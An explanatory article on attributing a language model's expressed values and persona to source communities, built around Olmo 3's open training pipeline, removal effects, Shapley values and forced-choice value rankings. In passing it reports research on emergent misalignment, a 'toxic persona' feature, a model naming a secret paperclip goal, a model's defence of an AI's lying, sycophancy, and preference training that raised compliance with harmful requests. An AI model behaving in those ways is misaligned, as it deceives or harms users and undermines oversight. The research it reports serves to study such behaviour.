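# Tracing which online communities shaped a language model's expressed values and persona

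## How community text becomes an assistant's character

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, mostly from the web. Much of this writing is people talking to one another on question-and-answer sites, hobby forums, fan-fiction archives and wiki discussion pages. Companies then train the model further until it works as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a recognisable manner and priorities.

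A model's expressed values are the priorities its answers show when a question forces a choice, for instance between frankness and tact, regardless of how the model describes itself. Its persona is the character, tone and self-description that stay stable across conversations. Tracing either one means asking which source communities it came from. A source community is a group of people who write in one online place or network and whose text is in the training data.

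The companies behind the best-known assistants do not publish their training data. The fullest public record is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage of training and release the text used, so a reader can follow a single forum thread from the web page to the finished assistant.

### From forum page to corpus

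Someone on a family-advice forum might ask whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan, and nine strangers might answer. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the public web, could then copy the page. Ettinger and colleagues start from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, which run to the end of 2024 and hold 252.6 billion documents. They extract the text from each page's code. Their filters then remove addresses on a blocklist for spam and adult content, pages too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which leaves 38.8 billion documents.

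Most of those are duplicates. Removing exact copies brings the number down to 12.8 billion. The pipeline then removes near-copies, such as the same thread on another site under a different header, and keeps whichever copy Common Crawl fetched last, so the surviving version may carry a scraper's address instead of the forum's. Finally, it deletes repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more, including many of the banners and footers where a site's name usually appears. About 9.7 billion documents are left.

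Two classifiers then sort the remaining pages. One assigns each page to one of 24 topics and matches the reference labels on about 76% of a held-out sample. The other scores a page's quality by how closely it resembles examples of good text. Those examples include several collections of chatbot dialogues and instructions, as well as ELI5, a collection of answers from the subreddit (a topic forum on Reddit) Explain Like I'm Five. One community's way of explaining things has therefore helped set the standard for text from all the others before any model is trained on the resulting data.

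Within each topic, Ettinger and colleagues discard the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeat the best up to seven times. They set each topic's share by training small trial models and checking which mixture best predicts the answers to benchmark questions, which gives far more weight to science and software than the web does. The nine strangers' advice could appear seven times or not at all, depending on how closely it reads like a tidy explanation. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) counts about 1.26 billion distinct documents in the final mixture, Dolma 3 Mix, after removing the repeats. By that count, at most about one in nine of the deduplicated web pages reached the model.

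### From corpus to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Olmo 3 goes through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss measures how poor the prediction was, and is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If the model gave "brother" a probability of one half, the loss at that point is 0.69; at one in a hundred it is 4.6. The model is made up of adjustable numbers called parameters, 7 or 32 billion of them here. The gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text, and unlike parameters they do not persist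 afterward.

Training on the thread therefore makes a very small change spread across billions of parameters, and every later document adds its own.

Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. High-scoring web pages make up over a fifth of the mixture, so a good forum page may appear again. Ettinger and colleagues also selected academically relevant subreddits and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions, which make up 5.9% of the mixture. A thread about a family quarrel would probably not qualify, but one from a history subreddit might. *Dolma* (2024) lists social media as a separate source in the project's older corpus, but the pretraining mixture of Dolma 3 has no such category.

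Midtraining also includes sample instructions with answers, and worked reasoning by other models. Olmo 3 is therefore trained on assistant-like text before post-training, the later stages that turn the predictor into an assistant. A short training extension on long documents comes between midtraining and post-training.

Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good replies to requests. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational version, has about 2.15 million prompts. About 300,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, but other models wrote most of the replies, and the developers replaced older models' answers with ones from GPT-4.1. They filtered for character as well as correctness, removing replies that named other AI developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values".

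The next stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The model receives pairs of replies to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In many of Olmo 3's pairs, the preferred reply is whatever the large model Qwen3 32B wrote and the rejected one comes from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, so no person expressed a preference. In other pairs, a GPT model judged the replies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a reward more likely. The reward comes either from a program that checks the answer or, for open conversation, from another language model. Olmo 3's expressed values do shift between these stages, though both come well after the model trained on text from the family-advice forum.

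### Where the community's name goes missing

A thread's web address is its most exact label. Common Crawl stores the address with the page, so an investigator can in principle group documents by site, though scraped copies complicate this. The text the model trains on does not include the address. The quiz questions draw on threads selected by subreddit name, but GPT-4o-mini's phrasing obscures most of what was distinctive about the people who posted there.

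Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages by topic and quality score, but not by format. Matlin and colleagues later added a label for format, such as question-and-answer forum or documentation, using a published scheme called WebOrganizer. Crossing 24 topics with 24 formats gave 576 bins, which let them trace benchmark performance to regions of the corpus. But a bin identifies a kind of writing rather than a community. The bin for social life in question-and-answer forums, for example, holds the family-advice site along with every other site of its kind, including ones whose members would strongly dislike each other. Post-training data usually has no community to identify, because a model wrote the replies.

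All of this can be checked for Olmo 3 only because its training data is open as well as its weights. Qwen 3 32B has open weights, so anyone can download its parameters, question it and inspect its activations, but researchers have no list of its training documents to search or score. Matlin and colleagues therefore rule out such models for tracing behaviour to documents. The models they consider suitable are the OLMo family, Pythia, and models trained on a corpus called the Common Pile. Ettinger and colleagues also count Marin and Apertus as fully open. So much of the evidence on provenance comes from a handful of models that are small by commercial standards, and it may not carry over to the assistants most people use.

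Olmo 3's developers publish the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 replies they trained it on, but nobody outside OpenAI and Alibaba can read the corpora used to train those two models. If Olmo 3 picked up some of its manner from them, researchers can't trace that part back to particular communities, even with Olmo 3's open data.

### Taught, or selected?

Suppose the finished assistant is patient and a little cautious about family loans. There are two accounts of how it got that way, and the forum plays a very different role in each.

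On one account, post-training teaches the character. *The persona selection model*, a short summary of work at Anthropic, calls this the natural guess and says it is partly true, since Anthropic does train its model Claude to respond warmly. Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes how developers train character. In the version Anthropic used in 2024, researchers wrote down a trait, and the model generated questions related to it, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they fit the trait. The ranking then served as training data. Companies also write long documents on how the model should behave and train it to follow them. Lambert and three co-authors built an open version of the method in 2025. When users tried to break the characters, trained ones held up better than those set by a written instruction. Different starting models also converged on similar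 personas.

That convergence is the strongest evidence for the teaching account, because characters inherited from pretraining should differ when the starting models do. But most starting models learn from much the same web text, which could also explain the convergence, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

The other account is the persona selection view. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model cannot predict a forum discussion well without simulating the people in it, with their goals, tempers and styles. Pretraining therefore yields a large repertoire of characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The copy on a discussion forum, *the persona selection model*, sets this out as a kind of statistical inference. Each training example counts as evidence about who the Assistant is:

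P(character | example) ∝ P(reply | prompt, character) × P(character)

The last term is what pretraining supplies. Take some invented numbers. If the odds after pretraining are nine to one that the Assistant is curt and not patient, and a patient reply is nine times likelier from a patient character, then one such reply makes the odds even and a second makes them nine to one for patience. (Marks and colleagues think the literal form of this, in which fine-tuning is nothing but such updating, too strong for the evidence.)

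On this view, a forum full of patient people raises the odds, before post-training, that the assistant will be patient. It also determines which other traits tend to go with patience, such as a particular attitude to lending money, so the assistant could acquire a value that nobody in post-training mentioned. Experiments support this kind of spillover. Models trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for example, that the United States had 38 states. Marks and colleagues also report that when they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that this answer came from post-training. That seems right, although the response to such a leading prompt reveals little about the assistant's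 character in ordinary use.

One reader of the forum copy objected that most of the evidence would have fitted the theory equally well if the results had been the opposite. For example, models trained to write insecure code become more broadly malicious, supposedly because malicious people write such code. But the reader argued that well-meaning amateurs write most insecure code, so a model that stayed harmless could also have counted as support. One of the essay's writers replied that the training examples were too blatant to look like amateur mistakes, and that the model should be compared with the same model before it was trained on them. The objector conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. Another reader doubted that the less healthy exchanges some users had with GPT-4o resembled anything in the pretraining text, and suspected that the model had learned this behaviour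 from training that favoured engagement.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their view explains, and expect that much heavier post-training could weaken it. The two accounts can also both be partly true of one model. For example, a developer's document might fix its honesty, while its attitudes to brothers and money come from wherever people discussed them. The accounts are harder still to separate in Olmo 3, because its midtraining data includes assistant-style text and it learns its replies from models that had their own pretraining corpora.

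The evidence has to address a more specific question than either account does. If the family-advice forum had been left out of the corpus and the rest of training had stayed the same, would the assistant weigh loyalty against caution differently when someone asks about lending money to a brother?

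## What it means to say a community shaped a value

Retraining the model without the family-advice forum would show whether the forum made a difference. But people who say a forum "shaped" an assistant may mean any of four claims, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

Exposure is the claim that the forum's text was in the training data. Resemblance is the claim that the assistant sounds like the forum's members or answers as they would. Causal contribution is the claim that the assistant's expressed values would be different if it had trained without the text. Elicitation is the claim that the text gave the model a disposition that later training brought out. The persona selection view describes post-training in general this way.

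Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish resemblance from cause. They call a source corroborative if it agrees with the model's output, and contributive if it is training text that influenced that output. A web page that gives the moon's diameter can corroborate a model's answer even if the model never trained on that page. They also warn that methods for finding contributive sources can return training text unrelated to the subject of the answer.

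### How the claims come apart

Exposure can easily occur without resemblance or influence. A thread can be in the training corpus while the assistant sounds nothing like the people who wrote it and would treat family loans the same way if it had been trained without the thread. An assistant can also resemble a community whose text it never saw. It might give exactly the advice that members of a private forum give, although no crawler ever reached the forum, because the assistant and the members picked up their caution from the same newspaper columns.

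For a forum to contribute causally, its text has to reach the model somehow, but it does not have to be in the model's own corpus. For example, Olmo 3 trained on GPT-4.1's replies. If the forum made those replies more cautious, it contributed to Olmo 3's caution, even if none of the forum's pages were in Olmo 3's corpus.

A community can also change a model without making it more like the community. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on a cleaned collection of web text and added varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content. They scored the toxicity of each model's writing from 0 to 100. On one set of prompts, the model whose corpus was 10% 4chan scored 49.50 after pretraining, compared with 41.40 for the model trained without 4chan. After DPO, the 4chan model was the less toxic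 of the two, scoring 27.45 compared with 38.86. The 4chan text probably gave the model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier for later training to reduce.

Adding 4chan text therefore made the finished model less like 4chan. The models were small, Li and colleagues trained only two per mixture, and no ordinary corpus is one-tenth 4chan. Still, the same text had opposite effects at two stages, so an investigator who reports a community's contribution has to say when they measured the value.

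Elicitation can occur without causal contribution. Suppose the family-advice forum supplied a cautious character and post-training selected it, but a dozen other forums supplied the same character. Leaving this forum out would change nothing. Causal contribution can also occur without elicitation, if the model already favours caution at the end of pretraining because of the forum and post-training leaves that preference unchanged.

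*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that pretraining makes dispositions available. The researchers found persona directions in Olmo 3 7B by subtracting the model's average activations when it wrote about, say, a harmless character from its average when it wrote about a cruel one. Adding the resulting direction to the activations makes the model's answers crueller. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still worked on the finished assistant, and the researchers conclude that post-training elicits personas rather than installing them. Their experiment shows that the dispositions were available early, but not that ordinary post-training draws on them, because the researchers added the directions themselves. A direction that forms so early also probably doesn't depend on any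 one forum.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, complicate that conclusion. They tested 30 models at 741 checkpoints, which are versions saved at different points in training. Each test presented a short moral story, inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, and had a user disagree. Most of the models already tended to give way before post-training, but the pattern of which stories a finished model gave way on formed mostly during post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, using the checkpoint after its own preference training as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting that pattern. Using a sibling with the same pretraining but different post-training removed only 19%. By analogy, a forum might supply a general caution about money, while post-training determines whether the model expresses it when the borrower is a brother.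 The elicitation account could then be right about the general caution but wrong about the attitude to brothers.

### The removal effect

Causal contribution is the easiest of the four claims to define exactly. Let N be the set of communities under study, and let v(S) be the value score of a model trained on the communities in S plus the rest of the corpus. The score might be the share of test questions on which the assistant puts caution ahead of loyalty. Then:

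removal effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The effect is positive if the community's text raises the score. An investigator can also remove several communities together and compare the scores. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of definition for image generators, with artistic styles or types of object as the groups. In that paper, a method designed to approximate removal identified the main contributor better than similarity between a generated image and each group's images did.

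Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds produce somewhat different models, so v(S) should be an average over runs. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), the noise between runs often hides the effect of removing one example. In an experiment with a small network in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), the predicted effects of removing single examples closely matched the real ones only when the researchers averaged over hundreds of runs. A whole forum should have a larger effect than one document, but a difference between two single runs is still weak evidence. Influence functions estimate removal effects without retraining, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues test them in *Under the Influence* (2026).

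The phrase "the rest of training stayed the same" is also ambiguous, because a model without the forum would write different answers during reinforcement learning and so train on different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two calculations. One trains the changed learner on the original later data, and the other lets the changed learner collect new data. In one of the paper's examples, a simple problem of repeated choices, the two calculations give effects of opposite sign. The second seems better for the family-advice forum, because a developer who never had the forum's text would have run the same procedure but trained on different answers.

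### The Shapley value

The removal effect compares the full set of communities only with the set that lacks one of them. The Shapley value also takes account of every smaller set. Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. For n communities, the Shapley value of community i is:

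φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, including the empty set, and the divisor is the number of such sets that are the same size as S. Equivalently, if the communities join the corpus one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of i is the average change in the score when i joins.

Shapley's formula is the only one that meets four conditions, as *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes. A community that never changes the score gets a share of zero. Two communities that always make the same difference get the same share. If the score is the sum of two other scores, each community's share is the sum of its shares for those two. The shares add up to the total change the communities make together.

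A share can be negative. Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 British health centres as the players and the performance of a colon cancer predictor as the score. The Nottingham centre's share was clearly negative. They suggest this was because age, the best predictor overall, did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients there. With a value score, a negative share means only that the community lowers the score, which may be good.

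The practical difficulty is that each possible set of communities needs its own model. Three communities require eight models, and twenty require more than a million. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders instead of working through every order.

### Three communities

In this example, members of two advice forums, A and B, mostly warn against lending to relatives, while members of a third, C, mostly lend to them. The scores are invented.

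| Communities in the corpus | Value score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| A, or B, or both | 0.60 |
| C alone | 0.35 |
| C with A, or B, or both | 0.55 |

With all three in the corpus, the score is 0.55. Removing only A leaves it at 0.55, because B is enough to produce the effect, so the removal effect of A is zero. The same is true of B. Removing both A and B lowers the score to 0.35, a loss of 0.20. Removing only C raises the score to 0.60, so its removal effect is −0.05.

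A community's Shapley value is its average effect on the score across the six orders in which the three communities can join. A raises the score by 0.20 in the three orders where it joins before B and changes nothing in the other three, so its Shapley value is 0.10. B's is also 0.10, for the same reason. C lowers the score by 0.05 whenever it joins, so its value is −0.05. The three values add up to 0.15, the difference between the score with all three communities (0.55) and the score with none (0.40).

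A developer deciding whether to filter out forum A needs its removal effect, which is zero because the assistant would be just as cautious without it. Someone asking whether the assistant is cautious because of forums of this kind needs the joint removal effect, 0.20. The Shapley share of 0.10 is useful for dividing credit or blame, for instance if a developer wanted to pay forums according to their influence. It doesn't predict the result of adding or removing A, which changes the score by either 0.20 or nothing. For C, the removal effect and the Shapley share are equal, because its effect doesn't depend on which other communities are present.

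Shapley shares also depend on where the investigator draws the boundaries between communities. Suppose A has two subforums, and either one would be enough to raise the score by 0.20. If the investigator counts them separately, three communities split the 0.20 equally, and B's share falls from 0.10 to about 0.067 although the corpus is unchanged. The removal effect of B is zero either way.

### When many communities hold the same view

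Forums A and B are an example of overdetermination, in which several causes are present and any one would have been enough. Overdetermination is probably normal for common values such as politeness or caution about money, since thousands of communities express them.

Philosophers have long had trouble with such cases. David Lewis described a cause as "something that makes a difference", compared with what would have happened without it. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), this kind of dependence is sufficient but not necessary for causation. In its standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other holds back on seeing this. The dictator would have died without the first assassin's shot, yet that shot killed him. Philosophers call this preemption. Lewis distinguished it from cases where both assassins'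 shots hit the target, about which he thought people had no clear judgement.

When two forums express the same value, both may shape the assistant, because the model trains on pages from both. But text that a model already predicts well tends to produce small gradients, so the forum whose pages come first may have more influence. Developers usually shuffle their data, so which forum comes first would usually be an accident. A removal effect of zero means that the assistant would have expressed the value just as much without the forum, but it doesn't show whether the assistant learned from that forum.

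Removing every community that states a view might not be enough either. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deleted every phrase built like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus, and models still learned the construction from related ones. In another experiment they describe, models failed to learn a pattern from indirect examples, so this doesn't always happen. Both experiments concern grammar, but something similar could well happen with values. A model might learn caution about family loans from text about contracts, divorces and broken friendships.

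Copying between sites creates a simpler kind of redundancy. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), two near-duplicate examples can each look highly influential, although adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. Summing their scores therefore counts the overlap twice. Deleting text can instead understate its influence. If a scraper has copied the family-advice forum, an investigator who deletes the forum's pages by web address may leave the copies in the corpus and find no effect. The copies are still the community's text, so the investigator should remove them too.

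### Whose text and whose view

Some of the forum's members also post elsewhere, so communities can overlap. Murata and colleagues assume that every training example belongs to exactly one group, and leave overlapping groups to future work. The removal effect can still be defined when groups overlap, as long as the investigator specifies which text to take out, such as everything posted on the forum or everything its members ever wrote. Both removals differ from supposing that the forum never existed, since its members might then have given the same advice somewhere else. For the Shapley value, the investigator must also decide how to treat a post that belongs to two communities, because it can't join the corpus separately with each.

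A community's text can include views its members reject, because people quote what they criticize. Imagine a forum whose members quote a popular writer's advice never to help relatives with money, and then argue against it. A search for the writer's phrases would find the forum, and a model trained on the forum's text would be exposed to the advice. If the assistant gives that advice, it resembles the writer and not the forum's members. The forum may still have contributed by repeating the advice so often, or it may have made the assistant less likely to give it. The 4chan result is a good reason not to guess the direction of the effect from the content. An investigator could test it by training one model without the quotations and another without the replies, and would need to attribute any effect to the forum's text without implying that its members held the view.

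Fiction about villains raises the same problem on a larger scale. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers found an internal feature they named the "toxic persona". The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly contained quotes from morally questionable characters. To look for the sources of similar features in four other models, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated those features. Documents near the top included fan-site descriptions of villains, blogs on politics and morals, and first-person accounts of abuse. It would be wrong to conclude from this ranking that people describing their own abuse had passed on a taste for domination.

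The ranking doesn't establish exposure, because the four models' training data is secret and the documents came from Olmo 3's corpus as a stand-in. It doesn't establish cause either, and Vetter and colleagues call their attribution correlational. When they trained models further on human-written documents of this kind, the models did not become coherently malicious. But when they trained models on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the documents, up to 10.42% of one model's answers were misaligned. Pairs based on random documents gave 3.96% at the same setting, so the content mattered as well as the format. One explanation they offer is that the new pairs attached an existing character to the assistant's role, which would be elicitation.

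Some evidence counts against such a simple account. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had three models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters. None of the characters reproduced the answers of models trained on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample of those a model could have learned from fiction, but the result suggests that the insecure-code models had not just taken on the role of a stock villain.

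### Text that matters only in combination

A community's text may have no effect unless another community's text is also in the training data. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) asked Qwen 2.5 32B to justify an AI's lying, and traced its privacy-based defence to journalism about sentient AI together with policy writing on data rights. The answer might have needed both, but the attribution method can't show that either would have been useless alone, because it assumes that the effect of removing a set of documents is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

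Suppose two communities, D and E, have no effect separately but raise the score by 0.20 together. Removing either one lowers the score by the full 0.20, so adding the two removal effects gives 0.40, twice what the pair contributed. Their Shapley shares are 0.10 each, the same as for forums A and B. An investigator could not tell from the Shapley shares alone whether either community would have been enough by itself or both were needed.

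## Measuring the values that are to be traced

A removal effect is the difference between two value scores, so it can be no more reliable than the scores. If a score meant to measure caution instead measures how often the assistant declines to answer, an investigator could trace the score correctly and still be wrong about where the caution came from.

### A ranking from forced choices

The most detailed measurement of an open model's values is in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* by Sun, Conmy and Engels. They studied Olmo 3 7B Instruct using 43,960 requests that each force a choice between two values, much as the question about lending to a brother sets loyalty against caution.

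Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had Claude models and OpenAI's o3 write requests that make it hard to serve both values in a pair. In one, a user who is about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described seven possible answers per value, from strongly opposing it (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A language model acting as judge then matches the tested model's reply to these descriptions, and the value with the higher score is taken as the one the model favoured in that reply.

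Sun and colleagues grouped the values into 265 broader ones, so that each appears in about 330 questions on average. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into a ranking. Each value gets a strength θ, and the chance that value A wins against value B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(A) − θ(B))))

*Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* fitted the same kind of model to commercial assistants, with an extra term for questions worded to favour one side. Grok-4 scored 3.69 on "dramatic craft" and −3.41 on "narrative restraint", a difference of 7.10, which means it should favour dramatic craft in 99.9% of evenly worded choices between the two. For GPT-4.1-mini the difference was 1.73, which gives 85%.

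These strengths describe some models much better than others. When fitted to 90% of the questions, they correctly predicted the model's choices on the rest 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking is therefore a weak predictor of what a model like o4-mini will choose next.

The test probably under-represents the values that online communities were most likely to supply, because of how its questions were chosen. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 410,000 requests and, for this set, kept those on which twelve commercial models disagreed most. Values that all twelve share would rarely decide the responses to these requests, but shared values are what one would expect models to learn from the same web text. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the list of values leans toward those Claude expresses, and that Claude models did most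 of the judging.

### Where Olmo 3's ranking moved

Sun and colleagues ran the test on the pretrained model and again after each later stage. Olmo 3 Instruct goes through supervised fine-tuning twice, first on worked reasoning and then on conversational replies. The ranking changed most in the second round and in DPO, less in the first round, and least in reinforcement learning. Values related to safety, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose during fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. Ai2, which built Olmo, reports a similar finding by the interpretability company Goodfire that preference training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

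Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changed little because it rewarded only answers a program could check. That can't be the whole explanation, since Olmo 3's developers also used a language model to reward responses in open conversation.

An investigator who sees only the finished assistant therefore has little reason to attribute its place in the ranking to a pretraining community. If a value rose during DPO, the preference pairs are the first place to look. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) supports this with a different test and an older model. Before post-training, OLMo 2 mostly favoured universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and often favoured conformity, but fine-tuning changed this profile drastically.

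Still, a large change in post-training doesn't show that pretraining contributed little. The pretrained model's scores are hard to interpret because the model continues text and has not yet learned to reply as an assistant. It may comply with a harmful request only because compliance is a likely continuation. Some of the change in scores during fine-tuning may therefore come from the model learning to answer questions rather than from a change in its values.

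Pretraining can also affect later stages of training. Developers often build a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, by further training a language model on people's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of starting model influenced these scores, even when the source and amount of preference data varied. A community could in principle influence an assistant through the pretraining of its reward model.

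Other models do not show Olmo's pattern exactly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) put 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models during post-training, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning largely set the models' positions. Standard preference data changed them little, apparently because the preferred and rejected replies expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers made the pairs differ in values, preference training did change the models' positions. Olmo's DPO pairs may have differed more, particularly in how readily the replies complied.

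A model's expressed values can suggest the wrong source. Bhatia and colleagues also found that fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. This neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies in that data and tended toward neutral refusals, rather than from a community of moderates.

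### When refusal looks like a value

In one of the test's questions, a user who claims to be helping the police with a cold case asks how to recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined. The judge gave its reply 0 for "experience sharing" and 2 for "legal justice", so legal justice won the comparison, although the reply did little to support either value.

Sun and colleagues checked how much refusals affect the rankings. For each value, they calculated the share of answers rated 6 that were refusals. For "intellectual property rights", for instance, the answer that most favours the value is consistently a refusal. They compared these shares with the rankings of the twelve commercial models. Claude models tended to rank values with larger refusal shares higher, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 strongly tended to rank them lower. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that Claude models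 refused up to seven times as often as others. It may also partly explain why Claude and Grok have such predictable rankings, since consistently refusing or complying would decide many comparisons between values in the same direction.

The same problem affects the result for Olmo. Most of its value change during DPO came from a lower tendency to refuse, and Sun and colleagues' method for predicting the change from the training data probably picked up the same thing. The apparent changes across 265 values may therefore mostly reflect this one change in habit.

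To remove the confounder, they generated new requests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not refuse, with no refusals among the reference answers. The correlation with the original refusal shares weakened but remained, which suggests that refusal was not the only link between the values. A model that favours one safety-related value tends to favour the others even when no answer is a refusal. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to express one value also made them express related values more.

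Training a model to refuse more requests can also raise its scores for particular values, which could easily send an investigator after the wrong community. Suppose an assistant's score for intellectual property rights rises. The investigator might search the corpus for forums of illustrators who resent copying, when the cause was fine-tuning examples in which the assistant refuses to help with burglary. It would be safer to measure refusal separately, and to trace a particular value only if its score changes more than the change in refusal would predict.

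### Wording, format and role

Many value tests use multiple-choice questions, and the layout of the options can matter more than the question. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave four families of models many versions of the same questions and measured how often each question's most common answer came up. That share averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about values and opinions. Paraphrasing had little effect on the value questions, which stayed at 0.888, but reordering the options lowered them to 0.328, so the most common answer appeared in only about a third of the orderings. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared three scoring methods and found large volatility with all of them, so changing how researchers extract the answer doesn't solve the problem.

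The ranking test used on Olmo avoids the option-order problem because the model writes a free reply. *MillStone* (2025) describes research in which models, especially those with at least 34 billion parameters, gave consistent value judgements across paraphrases and languages, sometimes more consistent than people's. But most fully open models, the ones researchers can trace, have fewer than 34 billion parameters.

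A model forced to choose can also appear to have a preference even when its choices are inconsistent. MINT, a research group, had models choose between saving one alligator and increasing amounts of human happiness. A model that values happiness should choose it more often as the amount grows. In comparisons of this kind, models' rankings rose steadily with the amount only 59.5% of the time on average, though letting them reason first generally helped.

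Letting a model reason before it answers can even change how its values appear to relate to its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey answers from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in known proportions. The models sided with the larger group more often than its share of the data would predict when they had to answer immediately, but stayed close to that share when they reasoned first. Two investigators studying models trained on the same data could therefore disagree about whether a model exaggerates its sources or reproduces them, depending on whether they let it reason.

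The values a model expresses also depend on the task it is doing when questioned. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million paired choices from five models, either with no context or while the model was writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. Context changed the answers far more than paraphrasing did. The broad order of the models' priorities stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. When ranking countries without context, all five models favored the Global North more than they did on average across contexts. Answers to questions asked without context therefore don't represent a model's average across contexts.

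Mistaking imitation for the assistant's own values is a particular danger when the suspected source is Reddit. A model writing a Reddit post may well express values common on the site, even if the assistant doesn't rely on those values when someone asks for advice. Assigning the model a role has a similar effect, and *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) lists the user's identity and the model's version among the other things that change political answers. Anyone tracing the default assistant's values should test it without a role, on the tasks people bring to it, and use the same prompts before and after removing a community's text.

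Training can change a model's score on a values test for reasons that may have nothing to do with the content of the training text. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning shifted models' scores on that test, but that politically rich text did not shift them differently from neutral text. An experiment that measures the effect of adding a political forum to the training data therefore needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

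### Measuring the communities

An investigator who claims that an assistant resembles a community also has to measure the community. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (Borenstein, Arora and colleagues, 2024) measured the values of 11,616 subreddits using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include tradition, security and benevolence. One classifier estimates whether a post concerns each value, and a second estimates whether the post favours or opposes it. Each subreddit's profile is an average over up to 1,000 posts and comments.

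The second classifier is important because talking about a value is different from holding it. The profiles for the religion and atheism subreddits both show frequent talk about tradition and a negative attitude to it. The negative attitude is surprising for the religion subreddit. Perhaps people post there mostly to complain, or perhaps the classifier, which was trained on other kinds of text, misreads their posts.

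The checks by Borenstein and colleagues don't rule out either explanation. Three people ranked posts by how strongly the posts related to a value, and their rankings correlated with each other at 0.63 on average. The first classifier's ranking correlated at 0.51 with the three people's combined ranking. The second classifier, which judged whether a post favoured or opposed a value, scored 0.72 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

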